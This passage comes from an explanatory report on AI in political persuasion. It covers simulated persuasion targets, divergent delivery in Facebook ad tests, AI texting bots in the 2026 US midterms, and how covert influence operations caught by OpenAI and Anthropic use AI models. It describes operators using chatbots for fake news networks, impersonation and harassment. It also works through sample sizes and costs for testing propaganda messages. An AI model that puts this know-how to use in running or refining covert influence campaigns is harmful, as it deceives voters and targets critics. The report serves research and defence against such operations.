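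Cheng and You had 45 people read transcripts and judge whether the listener's changes of position were reasonable, but did not try to persuade anyone. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) also leaves tests on real users to future work. Its added reward for lasting agreement made simulated people less likely to agree and then back out. El and Zou took the rare step of trying their trained sales pitches on real people, but they measured preference rather than whether people changed their minds.

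*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated listeners with people. Participants argued with GPT-5 and reported their belief after each of its messages. In one analysis, 44 people barely changed their beliefs, while 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted. Ordinary language models told to play the listener didn't reproduce these patterns.

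Moore and colleagues therefore built a simulated listener that keeps track of several related beliefs and adjusts their probabilities after each argument. A language model rated it 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary simulated listener. Seeming human to a language model is a weak test, though, and doesn't show that the listener can identify the better of two messages.

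In their comparison of persuaders, a naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated listener towards its side but moved the new one slightly away from it. Changing the listener also changed how leading AI models ranked as persuaders, so an operator's choice of model could depend on which simulator they used.

### Simulating a whole campaign

Some researchers simulate an entire social network. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) used 50 AI agents. Ten ran an influence operation to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign.

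*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system, released in August 2026. It takes a campaign through ten phases, from studying the audience to spreading material, revising the plan and evaluating the result. AI operators post under public accounts, while a hidden manager agent reviews progress and sends them new guidance. Each campaign has a matching run with the same simulated civilians but no operators. This comparison is an advantage of simulation, because nobody can rerun a real election without the campaign.

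The main experiments used 13 pairs of runs, with 10,000 civilians in each run and 1,000 operators in the campaign runs. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. A run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators served only to show that the software could handle that many.

The civilians don't change their minds by thinking about what they read. When one of them encounters a relevant post, a language model judges it, and a formula sets the change:

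**change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence**

The language model supplies the values for persuasiveness, direction and confidence. The researchers set the update rate, and doubling it would double how far any given post moves a simulated civilian, unless the civilian had reached the end of the scale. The results are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this means only that the simulator produces movement consistently from run to run. The reported runs used the same model, Gemma 4 31B, to write the posts and judge how persuasive they were.

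A shift in opinion in a simulated population is not evidence that real people would change their minds. Olejnik and colleagues present IO Factory as a way to make assumptions explicit and rehearse defences, and they state that its results do not estimate real-world persuasion. To use it for forecasting, someone would have to set its parameters using data from experiments on people, such as the eight-week study of AI assistants by Velez and colleagues.

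## How do campaigns test messages on live voters, and what has AI added?

Campaigns can test ads on voters quickly and cheaply through platforms such as Facebook, but the platforms show different ads to different kinds of people, which can make a less effective ad look better. In the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns also used AI systems that held text conversations with voters, sending millions of texts and recording the replies. No campaign appears to have published a controlled test of whether these systems win votes.

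### How ad delivery undoes random assignment

Facebook's A/B testing tool randomly decides which ad each person *could* see, but not who actually sees it. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain the difference. Suppose a campaign wants to compare an ad about hospitals with one about taxes:

1. The campaign chooses an audience, such as all adults in one state.
2. The platform randomly makes each person eligible for one of the two ads. At this point, the two groups are alike.
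3. When an eligible person opens the app, the campaign's ad competes with other advertisers' ads in an auction. The result depends on the bids and on the platform's prediction of how this person will respond to this ad.
4. The hospital ad wins more auctions for people who follow health charities, and the tax ad wins more for people who read about business.
5. The platform reports total responses to each ad, broken down at most by broad traits such as age and gender.

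This pattern, called divergent delivery, can reverse the result of a test. Suppose people who follow politics closely click on the hospital ad 5% of the time and the tax ad 6%, while everyone else clicks on the hospital ad 1% of the time and the tax ad 2%. The tax ad does better with both groups. But if close followers make up 80% of the people who see the hospital ad and only 30% of those who see the tax ad, the overall click rate is 4.2% for the hospital ad and 3.2% for the tax ad, so the hospital ad appears to win.

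Braun and Schwartz found divergent delivery in a test of 14 ads that they ran with the City of Detroit in 2018, mostly to recruit city employees. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for domestic violence officers, but 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers. The researchers could have corrected for gender, but not for all the interests and habits that the platform uses but does not report.

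A control group doesn't solve this problem. Facebook can withhold an ad from a random share of the people who would otherwise have seen it, which fairly measures the ad's effect on the people it reaches. But if the hospital ad gains 3 points with one set of people and the tax ad gains 2 points with another, the campaign still doesn't know which ad would do better with the same people.

### How common the problem is

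Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured the problem using data that outsiders can't see. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time. The researchers compared audiences on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta's systems use to summarise a person for ad targeting. They treated a gap of more than 0.2 standard deviations as meaningful, which is 10 percentage points for a yes-or-no trait that half of people have.

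In 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the comparisons exceeded this threshold. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, only 0.16% did. The 22% figure overstates the problem for someone comparing two messages, because many advertisers had deliberately given their ads different audiences or budgets. When both ads had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding, the figure was 14.4% for ads seeking an action such as a purchase, and 5.1% for ads meant to reach as many people as possible.

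Even an imbalance below the threshold can matter, because differences between messages are so small. In the hospital and tax example, a 10-point difference in the share of people who follow politics closely would change an ad's click rate by 0.4 percentage points, twice the improvement Meta got from training AdLlama.

Burtch and colleagues found no clear imbalance when each ad also used a single still image and people saw it only about once. Only three tests in their sample met all these conditions, and a search covering two years found just 17 more. Donati and Song used similar settings for their Facebook experiment, but very few advertisers do.

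Burtch and colleagues argue that advertisers often want divergent delivery, since the test then shows how each ad will perform when the platform delivers it normally. This is a good defence if the campaign will run the winning ad on the same platform with the same goal, but not if it wants to use the winning argument on television or in the post. Detroit wanted to use its results this way, and so would an operator trying to learn lessons for a later decisive push.

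### Ads made with AI

AI has also changed how campaigns make the ads they test. In August 2024, Higher Ground Labs, which funds political technology and runs an AI programme for Democrats and progressives, asked several agencies to make ads about abortion with four levels of AI use. It then tested 15 ads against a placebo in a survey of 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states.

Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) reports that AI-assisted ads were sometimes as persuasive as human-made ones. Greater use of AI was associated with better results, and the tests showed no backlash against it.

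These results are weak evidence that using more AI makes an ad better. There were only about four ads at each level, and the report says that teams with more AI expertise had an advantage, so the teams' skill may explain some of the pattern. If the respondents were evenly divided, about 2,400 people saw each ad. On a yes-or-no question, the standard error of the difference between two ads would be about 1.5 percentage points, nearly twice the average effect of a presidential ad in 2020, so the trial could have missed a small backlash. Higher Ground Labs also stands to benefit if campaigns adopt the technology it funds.

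### AI text conversations in the 2026 midterms

AI texting systems answer voters directly. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Convos, which sells one of these systems, advises campaigns to open with a brief introduction and a question. Its chief executive says the AI replies within 30 seconds, in any language. CMOtech US describes a competing product that answers in the candidate's voice, using the campaign's platform and approved messages, and passes sensitive exchanges to staff.

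The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 (just under 1%) responded.

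Another company, Vector Political, gave NPR similar numbers: 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations in the first half of the year, or about one conversation per 100 texts. It also said 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The response rate may be higher than the conversation rate because it includes people who asked the company to stop, or because the company texted the same people several times.

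The number of campaigns using AI texting is unknown, partly because many clients prefer to keep their use private. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026. By October, these systems could hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House in West Virginia, used AI texting. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that his campaign was listening.

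The systems also collect information for later messages. Convos shows campaigns which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often, according to Deseret News (2026). The product described by CMOtech US adds each exchange to the voter's file, so a campaign can group people by what they said instead of relying only on demographics.

Taylor won by a large margin, but that is weak evidence that the chatbot helped. The companies' figures are counts of texts and conversations, so they don't show how the same voters would have behaved without that contact.

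Some of the strongest criticism comes from companies that sell conventional political texting, which have a commercial reason to dislike AI. Josh Justice, who runs one of them, told NPR that it is unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, and that a disclaimer would help but defeat the original purpose of texting. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run another, warned that a chatbot could give false information, or that users could lead it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who sometimes gets five political texts a day, said the texts make her "super, super annoyed" and that she can't tell who is sending them.

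### Getting people to talk, then changing their minds

A campaign has to get a voter's attention before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and watching a three-minute video each raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. A second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign ads on three issues and again found no advantage for the chatbot.

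The chatbot in the first experiment was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or falsely claimed to be human. Disclosing that it was an AI might still reduce the number of people who reply, but the experiment couldn't test this because the participants were paid to take part.

The researchers then tried to recruit people for conversations outside the experiments. About $200 of Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot produced 55 conversations. The researchers also offered people $1 to talk, and estimated what a paid survey panel would cost. They calculated the cost per vote by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect.

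| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper mainly because the researchers assumed that ads keep only 1% of their survey effect in the real world, while conversations keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. At the median, a vote won by ads would cost about $7. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, even the cheapest chatbot option would cost about $340 per vote. The researchers also used practitioners' estimate of $50 per 1,000 ad showings, but Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10, which would put ads at $5 to $16 per vote even under the 1%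 assumption.

More persuasive models would lower the cost of chatbot persuasion, but probably not enough to settle the comparison. In the later study of frontier models by three of the same researchers, conversations about immigration were 1.5 times as persuasive as the video. That would cut the cost by a third, but the other assumptions change it much more.

The other difficulty is scale. When Chen and colleagues offered $1, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. They estimate that showing the ad to 130 million Americans would win 57,000 votes. Texting seems to have a similar limit, since Defend Our Courts needed about 110 texts for each person who responded. If a text cost 3 cents, each response would cost $3.30.

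Waiting for people to bring up politics themselves would be even slower. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%.

AI may be less persuasive by text message than in experiments with long replies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI wrote replies averaging 294 words and beat elite debaters by 4.1 points, even after the debaters had practised against it. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words and human writing speeds, it only tied with them. A texting system that matched elite debaters would still be impressive, and no campaign could hire enough of them to answer thousands of voters a day.

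### What conversation logs can teach

A campaign can learn from conversation logs what its voters ask about and where the chatbot gives bad answers. The logs are a less reliable guide to what voters in general care about, because the 1% who reply are unlikely to be typical. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people would probably be a better guide than 10,000 replies.

Campaigns can also use logs to find which opening text gets more replies, as long as they randomly choose who receives each one. They can do this because, unlike an advertiser on Facebook, they have the phone numbers and control who gets which text. With 100,000 people per opening and a reply rate of 1%, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.04 percentage points, giving the campaign an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 1.13%. But replies are a form of engagement, and a provocative opening may get more of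 them by annoying people.

It is much harder to learn from logs which arguments persuade. Suppose 60% of voters who hear about hospitals say at the end of the conversation that they support the candidate, compared with 40% of those who hear about taxes. The hospital argument may be better, or the chatbot may mostly use it with people who ask about hospitals, and those people may already have leaned towards the candidate. Voters who dislike an argument may also stop replying, so the log never records their final opinion.

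The same problem affects any reward model trained on the logs. Without before-and-after ratings like those in the *Levers* experiments, the model could learn which texts keep people talking or make them sound friendly, but not which ones change their minds.

A carefully chosen control group would help. The simplest approach is to leave a random part of the list untexted and compare turnout using public records. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* measured the effect of letters on turnout in a field experiment. One type of letter raised turnout by 0.6 points, while the estimate for another was 0.1 points, too small to interpret. But the two types went to groups of voters with very different usual turnout (33% and 69%), so the result doesn't show which letter was better.

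The low reply rate makes this kind of test very insensitive for AI texting. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points and a text has no effect on people who ignore it. If 0.9% of people reply, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.09 points. Detecting an effect that small on a yes-or-no outcome would take nearly 5 million people in each group.

A more efficient test would randomly assign people only after they reply, half to the persuasive chatbot and half to one that just explains when and where to vote, and then survey both groups. If 10,000 people replied and one in ten of them answered the survey, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, and the campaign could reliably detect an effect of about 9 points. That might be enough to show that the chatbot works at all. But distinguishing between two chatbots whose effects differ by 2 points would take about 9,800 survey respondents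 for each, or roughly 20 million texts at these response rates.

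## Do covert influence operations test their messages?

Most of the covert operations that investigators have described seem to produce messages without testing them, even though covert operators have as much reason as open campaigns to find out which messages work, and AI gives them plenty of variants to compare. The most detailed accounts come from two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and five OpenAI reports from between June 2025 and August 2026 describe no controlled comparison of messages. One operator planned repeated testing on Facebook. Several others tailored messages to audiences or counted likes and views, but neither practice is a controlled comparison.

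### What would count as a test

Four signs help to separate a message test from ordinary propaganda work:

- Variants: the operator has several messages with the same aim.
- Assignment: it decides in advance which audience will see which message.
- Measurement: it records an outcome for each message.
- Revision: it changes later messages because of those results.

Each sign has other explanations. An operator may want 50 wordings of a claim so that one author looks like 50 people. It may count likes to justify an invoice, or revise a slogan to fix its grammar. The signs are much stronger evidence of testing when the results for particular variants lead to particular changes.

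Even all four signs don't guarantee a controlled comparison, because the operator may have shown each message to a different kind of person.

For an AI developer, the clearest evidence of message testing would be a user pasting in the results for each variant and asking the model for more messages like the one that performed best. None of the six reports describes a user doing this.

### Many versions, no results

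The largest set of variants in Anthropic's report came from LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The agency used Anthropic's AI model Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 fake news websites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

LKM rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. One day in September 2025, its sites also published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each region.

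This is good evidence of variants and planned assignment, but Anthropic reports no comparison of how the variants performed. The network would also have made a poor test. Stories that push readers in opposite directions have different aims, so comparing their clicks wouldn't show which was better at achieving the same goal. The regional versions did share an aim, but they reached different readers through different sites, so any difference in clicks might not have come from the text. Anthropic's explanation for the opposing stories is that the agency supported whichever side was paying.

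In Kenya, one person had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50. Some praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator had chosen the messages beforehand and used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic concludes that the model's main value was volume and the appearance of authenticity, although 50 wordings would be more than enough for a test.

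A Bangladeshi operation was even less suited to learning from its audience. Its software prompted Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 image prompts, all supporting the Awami League party. A second program could schedule the resulting videos on YouTube a month or more ahead. An operator who schedules videos that early has little opportunity to adjust the next one based on reactions to the last.

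Posting on both sides of an argument isn't necessarily a test either. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI describes a Chinese operation, "Uncle Spam", that wrote posts for and against US tariffs. The company thinks the aim was to exploit existing divisions.

The same question applies to more automated operations. The New York Times investigated networks of AI bots in September 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the findings, state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms used open-source Chinese models to run thousands of fake accounts. One firm, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before an election.

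IntelEye says this was defensive research into how people could misuse AI, and that the bots were not very successful at boosting engagement. Even if the company was running an experiment, the published account includes no results for different messages. The same article quotes Meta's description of automated systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". Adapting content could mean translating it, tailoring it or improving it in response to results, and only the last would be evidence of message testing.

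### The cases that come closest

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that a covert operation intended to test its messages. OpenAI believes the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The operators used ChatGPT to edit a report on their Facebook work. The report proposed combining ordinary posts with paid ads, supported by "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences".

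That phrase covers most of the elements of a message test. If the operators had carried out the plan with Facebook's advertising tools, they would have received separate figures for each ad, though uneven delivery could still have misled them. But OpenAI describes only the plan and reports no results, and its published examples of the operation's posts about data centres came from X.

OpenAI also writes that the operators were "testing narratives" about American data centres. The posts used an existing public concern about electricity prices. "Testing" here seems to mean trying out that argument, because OpenAI doesn't describe the operators comparing it with another.

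Another promising case is "High Five", which OpenAI described in June 2025. Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, ran five TikTok channels promoting President Ferdinand Marcos. All five posted the same videos with different captions. This is consistent with a test of the captions, and the company also had ChatGPT produce statistical analyses of the operation.

But the analyses were for sales pitches, and OpenAI reports no comparison of captions. The channels also had different followers, so a difference in views could have come from the audience. Views ranged from under 100 to over a million, a far wider range than captions alone would plausibly explain. The company may simply have wanted one operation to look like five independent channels.

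A Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, provides a rare example of a visible revision. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan the campaign. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

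The campaign used a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". In November, accounts began posting a more idiomatic version. One YouTube channel posted the same video three times, first with an English title, then with the original hashtag, and then with the new one. It seems more likely that somebody noticed the awkward Japanese than that audience response led to the change. The three uploads look a bit like a test of labels, but no version had more than four views by 28 November.

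Other revisions also had internal causes. In an operation that OpenAI calls "No Bell", a manager sent Russian-language edits and detailed feedback on articles about African politics. Another Russian operation, "Stop News", used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta exposed it, probably in response to the exposure rather than to what readers liked.

The Iranian opposition operation in Anthropic's report got more direct feedback. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran had an AI agent impersonate an activist on Telegram and hold live conversations with his contacts. They also grouped people inside Iran by traits such as age, occupation and political views, and analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build profiles of dozens of individuals.

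Replies from real contacts are more informative than likes from fake accounts, because they could show the operator what concerned a particular person and how to continue the conversation. But Anthropic describes only tailoring and profiling in this case, with no comparison across similar people.

### Systems that vendors promised

Commercial operators often describe their systems in terms that suggest sophisticated testing. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, sold what it called a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The platform used census data, election results and millions of voter records to target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies.

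The company used Claude to build dashboards that tracked likes and views for the politicians it was promoting or attacking. One dashboard recorded millions of them for a senior official. But the platform also controlled about 1,000 fake accounts and had a setting for how many artificial views each politician should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The view count shown to a client would then mostly reflect the number someone had entered in the settings.

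The constituency targeting is evidence of planned assignment, but Anthropic doesn't describe the company comparing how different messages did in any constituency.

Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, suggest a more responsive system. Goldstein and Benson (2025), who studied the documents at Vanderbilt University, say in *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act* that the company builds psychological profiles from social media and can use AI personas that adapt during a conversation. GoLaxy has disputed the allegations. Adapting to one person is tailoring rather than message testing, and a description of what software can do is weaker evidence than a record of its use.

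The commercial influence-as-a-service network that Anthropic exposed in March 2025 is less informative. OpenAI later linked it to the operator behind "A2Z", a campaign OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The link is evidence that the operator moved between AI developers, but it doesn't show that the operator compared messages.

The table applies the four signs to the main cases.

| Operation | Variants | Planned assignment | Measured outcome | Revision in response | Best description |
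|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKM's fake news sites | Yes | By region and politics | None reported | None reported | Tailoring |
| Kenyan posts | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported | Mass production |
| Malaysian platform | Rewritten news stories | By constituency | Likes and views, including fake ones | None reported | Tailoring and sales claims |
| Chinese Facebook plan | Planned | Planned | Implied | Planned | Planned testing |
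| "High Five" | Different captions | By channel | Statistics for clients | None reported | Mass production and sales claims |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Two hashtags, used in turn | None reported | None reported for each hashtag | Reworded, probably for language | Revision without a known test |
| Iranian opposition network | Yes | By audience and individual | Replies | None reported across people | Tailoring |
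| IntelEye's bots | For and against Netanyahu | None reported | Low success, according to the firm | None reported | Disputed research |

### What operators tell their bosses

Internal reports might be a better source than marketing, because operators don't expect outsiders to read them. Several operators have asked ChatGPT to write or edit such reports. The reports mostly measure how much work staff have done.

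In "Sneer Review", a Chinese operation described in OpenAI's June 2025 report, users generated a performance review of their own campaign. It covered timelines, targeted platforms and routine tasks such as checking accounts. OpenAI found that the network's behaviour closely matched these procedures, so the review seems to have described the work accurately, but this doesn't show that the work changed anyone's opinion.

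Some operations set targets for output. The instructions for one campaign about an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator used Claude to score articles by a radio station's staff and recommend whom to keep or dismiss. The job contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Employees who want to keep their jobs therefore have a strong reason to follow the approved line, whether or not listeners find it convincing.

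The user behind the anti-Takaichi campaign also edited wider reports on Chinese "cyber special operations". According to one, a unit had published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. The unit was evidently willing to record a poor result, so internal reports aren't always exaggerated. But the published account doesn't include the wording or topics of the successful posts.

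OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operator who repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of activity on a set of Telegram channels. Such summaries could help a manager keep track of a dozen channels in different countries. They could also be the first step in comparing messages, but OpenAI doesn't report that the operator used them for comparison.

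Operators also report individual successes. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers the Russian operation "Dark Clark" and the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines". According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operations' internal reports claimed that news outlets had repeated their false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one.

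OpenAI found that the campaigns placing stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts. This finding could help an operator decide where to publish, but it wouldn't show which of two stories was more persuasive, because OpenAI compared distribution methods.

"Dark Clark" had people who could in principle have carried out better research. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did genuine research without knowing about the Russian connection. But the centre's stated subject was the Indian diaspora, so its existence isn't evidence that anyone tested political messages.

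The leaked files of the Social Design Agency, a Russian company, show how commercial incentives can distort this reporting. The agency worked on a campaign that copied the websites of Western news organisations. In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the agency exaggerated its impact to the Russian officials paying for it. It treated Western coverage of the campaign as evidence of success, even when the coverage exposed the campaign. A manager who relied on such reports would learn which activities drew attention from investigators and journalists, but not which messages persuaded voters.

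### Could an honest operator tell what works?

An operator that wanted accurate results would still have several problems, starting with its own fake engagement. In "Sneer Review", the operators generated 220 comments about a video attacking a Pakistani activist, and the video displayed 199 comments. OpenAI concluded that most of the visible engagement came from the operation itself.

Operators can sometimes compare messages despite fake engagement. If an operator adds 500 fake likes to every variant, their ranking stays the same. An operator that keeps good records could also subtract its own likes. This is harder when several contractors run the accounts, or when fake activity causes a platform to show a post to more real people. In the latter case, the number of real likes depends partly on the fake ones, so subtracting the fake likes doesn't give the number the post would have received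 without them.

The operator of a network like LKM's could easily misread its figures. In the network's first weeks, its DRC page was its most popular and most shared account, but most of the fake personas following the network then had ties to the DRC. Someone who looked only at the totals might have concluded that the DRC stories were unusually appealing.

View counts also depend heavily on which account posts the message. A Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Fish Food" generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet received over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

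The first tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views, but only about four times as many per follower. To compare the wordings, the operator would have needed to post each version many times from similar accounts.

Other operations get too little engagement to compare messages. STORM-2035, a likely Iranian operation, usually generated about a dozen tweets at a time. A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes. At 250 views each, a dozen tweets would have about 3,000 views and no likes, which suggests a true like rate below roughly 0.1%.

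If one wording had a like rate of 0.1% and another had 0.2%, an operator would need about 23,500 views of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 250 views per tweet, that is 94 tweets per wording, so a single batch would almost never identify the better message.

A large operation could overcome this problem by publishing many posts. The Chinese unit that published 50,000 posts had a success rate of at most 0.3% by its own measure. Detecting a theme that doubled this rate would take about 7,800 posts per theme, so 50,000 posts would be enough to compare six themes. This assumes that the operator randomly assigned themes to accounts and that one post's success didn't affect another's. Such a comparison would be a crude test of what people share, but there is no evidence that the unit ran one.

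Shares and comments don't show whether people have changed their minds. An operator could watch public opinion polls, but many events affect poll results at once.

A survey experiment would be more informative, and some covert operators could afford one. At $2.50 per respondent, testing five messages on 1,000 people each, plus a control group of 1,000, would cost $15,000. That is 2.5% of the $600,000 upper limit on the annual budget for the most ambitious of the African projects that the "Fish Food" operators asked ChatGPT about. Prices would differ outside the United States, and participants would know that they were in a survey. But the lack of attitude data in these cases is probably at least partly due to the operators' priorities.

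### Measuring attention from outside

Outside investigators often have to judge operations by their reach too. OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale, which rates operations from 1 to 6 by how far their material spreads between platforms and communities. OpenAI originally put "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. It lowered the rating to 2 after other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The scale helps investigators decide which operations deserve attention, but it doesn't measure persuasion.

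Web searches can be a better measure of whether real people noticed a story, since someone who searches for an invented scandal is at least curious about it. Researchers at Clemson University have used them to study Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for spreading fabricated stories through staged videos and fake news sites. If searches for a story's subject rise soon after it appears, and searches for similar subjects don't, the story is a plausible cause.

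Searching for a story doesn't show that a person believes it, because they may be checking whether it is false. Searches are also better for comparing whole stories than wordings. Two versions of a claim about the same politician would lead people to search for the same name, so the operator couldn't tell which version had prompted the searches.

Another Clemson study, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), measured persuasion more directly. It examined a Russian-linked website before and after it began using AI. After adopting AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In the researchers' own survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The site's operators could not have learned this from traffic alone.

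### When persuasion isn't the aim

Some propaganda can succeed without changing what people think about an issue. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Haifeng Huang found that Chinese students who were more familiar with government propaganda were more likely to think the government was strong and less willing to take part in dissent, but they were not more satisfied with the government. A message that nobody finds convincing could still discourage opposition by showing that the government can put it everywhere.

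Other operations try to crowd out real discussion. The "High Five" operators said they wanted to inundate comment sections on Facebook, so their success depends on their share of the comments. They generated several hundred comments for one news post, but it received about 23,000 in total, so they had little success there. An operator with this aim can judge its progress by counting comments and has less need to test its messages.

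Harassment may also be easier to measure than persuasion. The Chinese status reports claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, become less active or stopped posting. An operator can see that someone has stopped posting without surveying the public, and the change is much larger and more visible than a one-percentage-point shift in public opinion. But the operator can't be sure why the person stopped, especially if they also face threats offline.

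Not all of these claims of success were accurate. Several accounts that the user said the operation had attacked were still active at the end of November 2025. But the claims suggest that an operator could learn how to silence people even if it learned very little about how to persuade them.

### How much the missing evidence means

The lack of a documented test is some evidence that testing is uncommon among the operators that developers have caught. OpenAI and Anthropic publish notable cases, which would include a user who systematically fed in results and improved the winning message. Their reports are detailed enough to include posting schedules, staff assessments and the wording of hashtags.

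It is much weaker evidence about covert operations in general, because AI developers mostly see messages being written, while platforms mostly see the response to them. Anthropic says it loses visibility once an operation is live.

Developers also interrupt some operations early. Anthropic banned LKM before its network had built a real audience, so the operator may have had no useful results to guide the next round of articles. Stopping an operation early can prevent the operator from learning from its results, but it also makes it harder for investigators to tell whether the operator intended to.

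Operators that run open-weight models on their own computers are even harder to observe. The Chinese status reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, and the bot networks in the New York Times investigation used open-source models. If one of these operators measured attitudes through private surveys, it could test its messages without an AI developer or a social media platform seeing the results.

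## Do many small attempts prepare an operator for a decisive push?

An operator may expect little from any single small campaign and still run dozens of them, hoping to learn what will work in a decisive push. This is the later, high-stakes use of a message, such as in the last weeks before a vote. The plan depends on four premises:

1. Failures are cheap, so the operator can afford many of them.
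2. Results are measurable, so it can tell which messages persuaded people.
3. Lessons transfer, meaning that a message that beats its rivals in a small attempt also beats them in the push.
4. The push comes before conditions change.

If all of these conditions hold, an operator could fail in every small attempt and still go into the push better prepared than a rival that had saved its money. If the results are mostly noise, or the ranking of messages by effectiveness changes before the push, the operator learns almost nothing useful however often it tries.

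The easiest premise to accept is that an operator loses little when an attempt fails. A survey respondent costs about $2.50, and AI drafts cost almost nothing. The effects of messages also fade. In the chatbot experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, an effect of about 13 points shrank to about 5 within five weeks. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion, less than one point would remain after 15 weeks. The effect of a message that puts people off probably fades in much the same way, so a mistake in spring may not lose votes in November. The main exception is a covert operator that tests on a real audience, because it risks losing its accounts every time it posts.

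Measuring persuasion is harder. Surveys can do it, but the covert operators that investigators have caught mostly counted posts and views. Even an operator that can measure persuasion has to decide how many people to test its messages on.

### How much to test before using the winner

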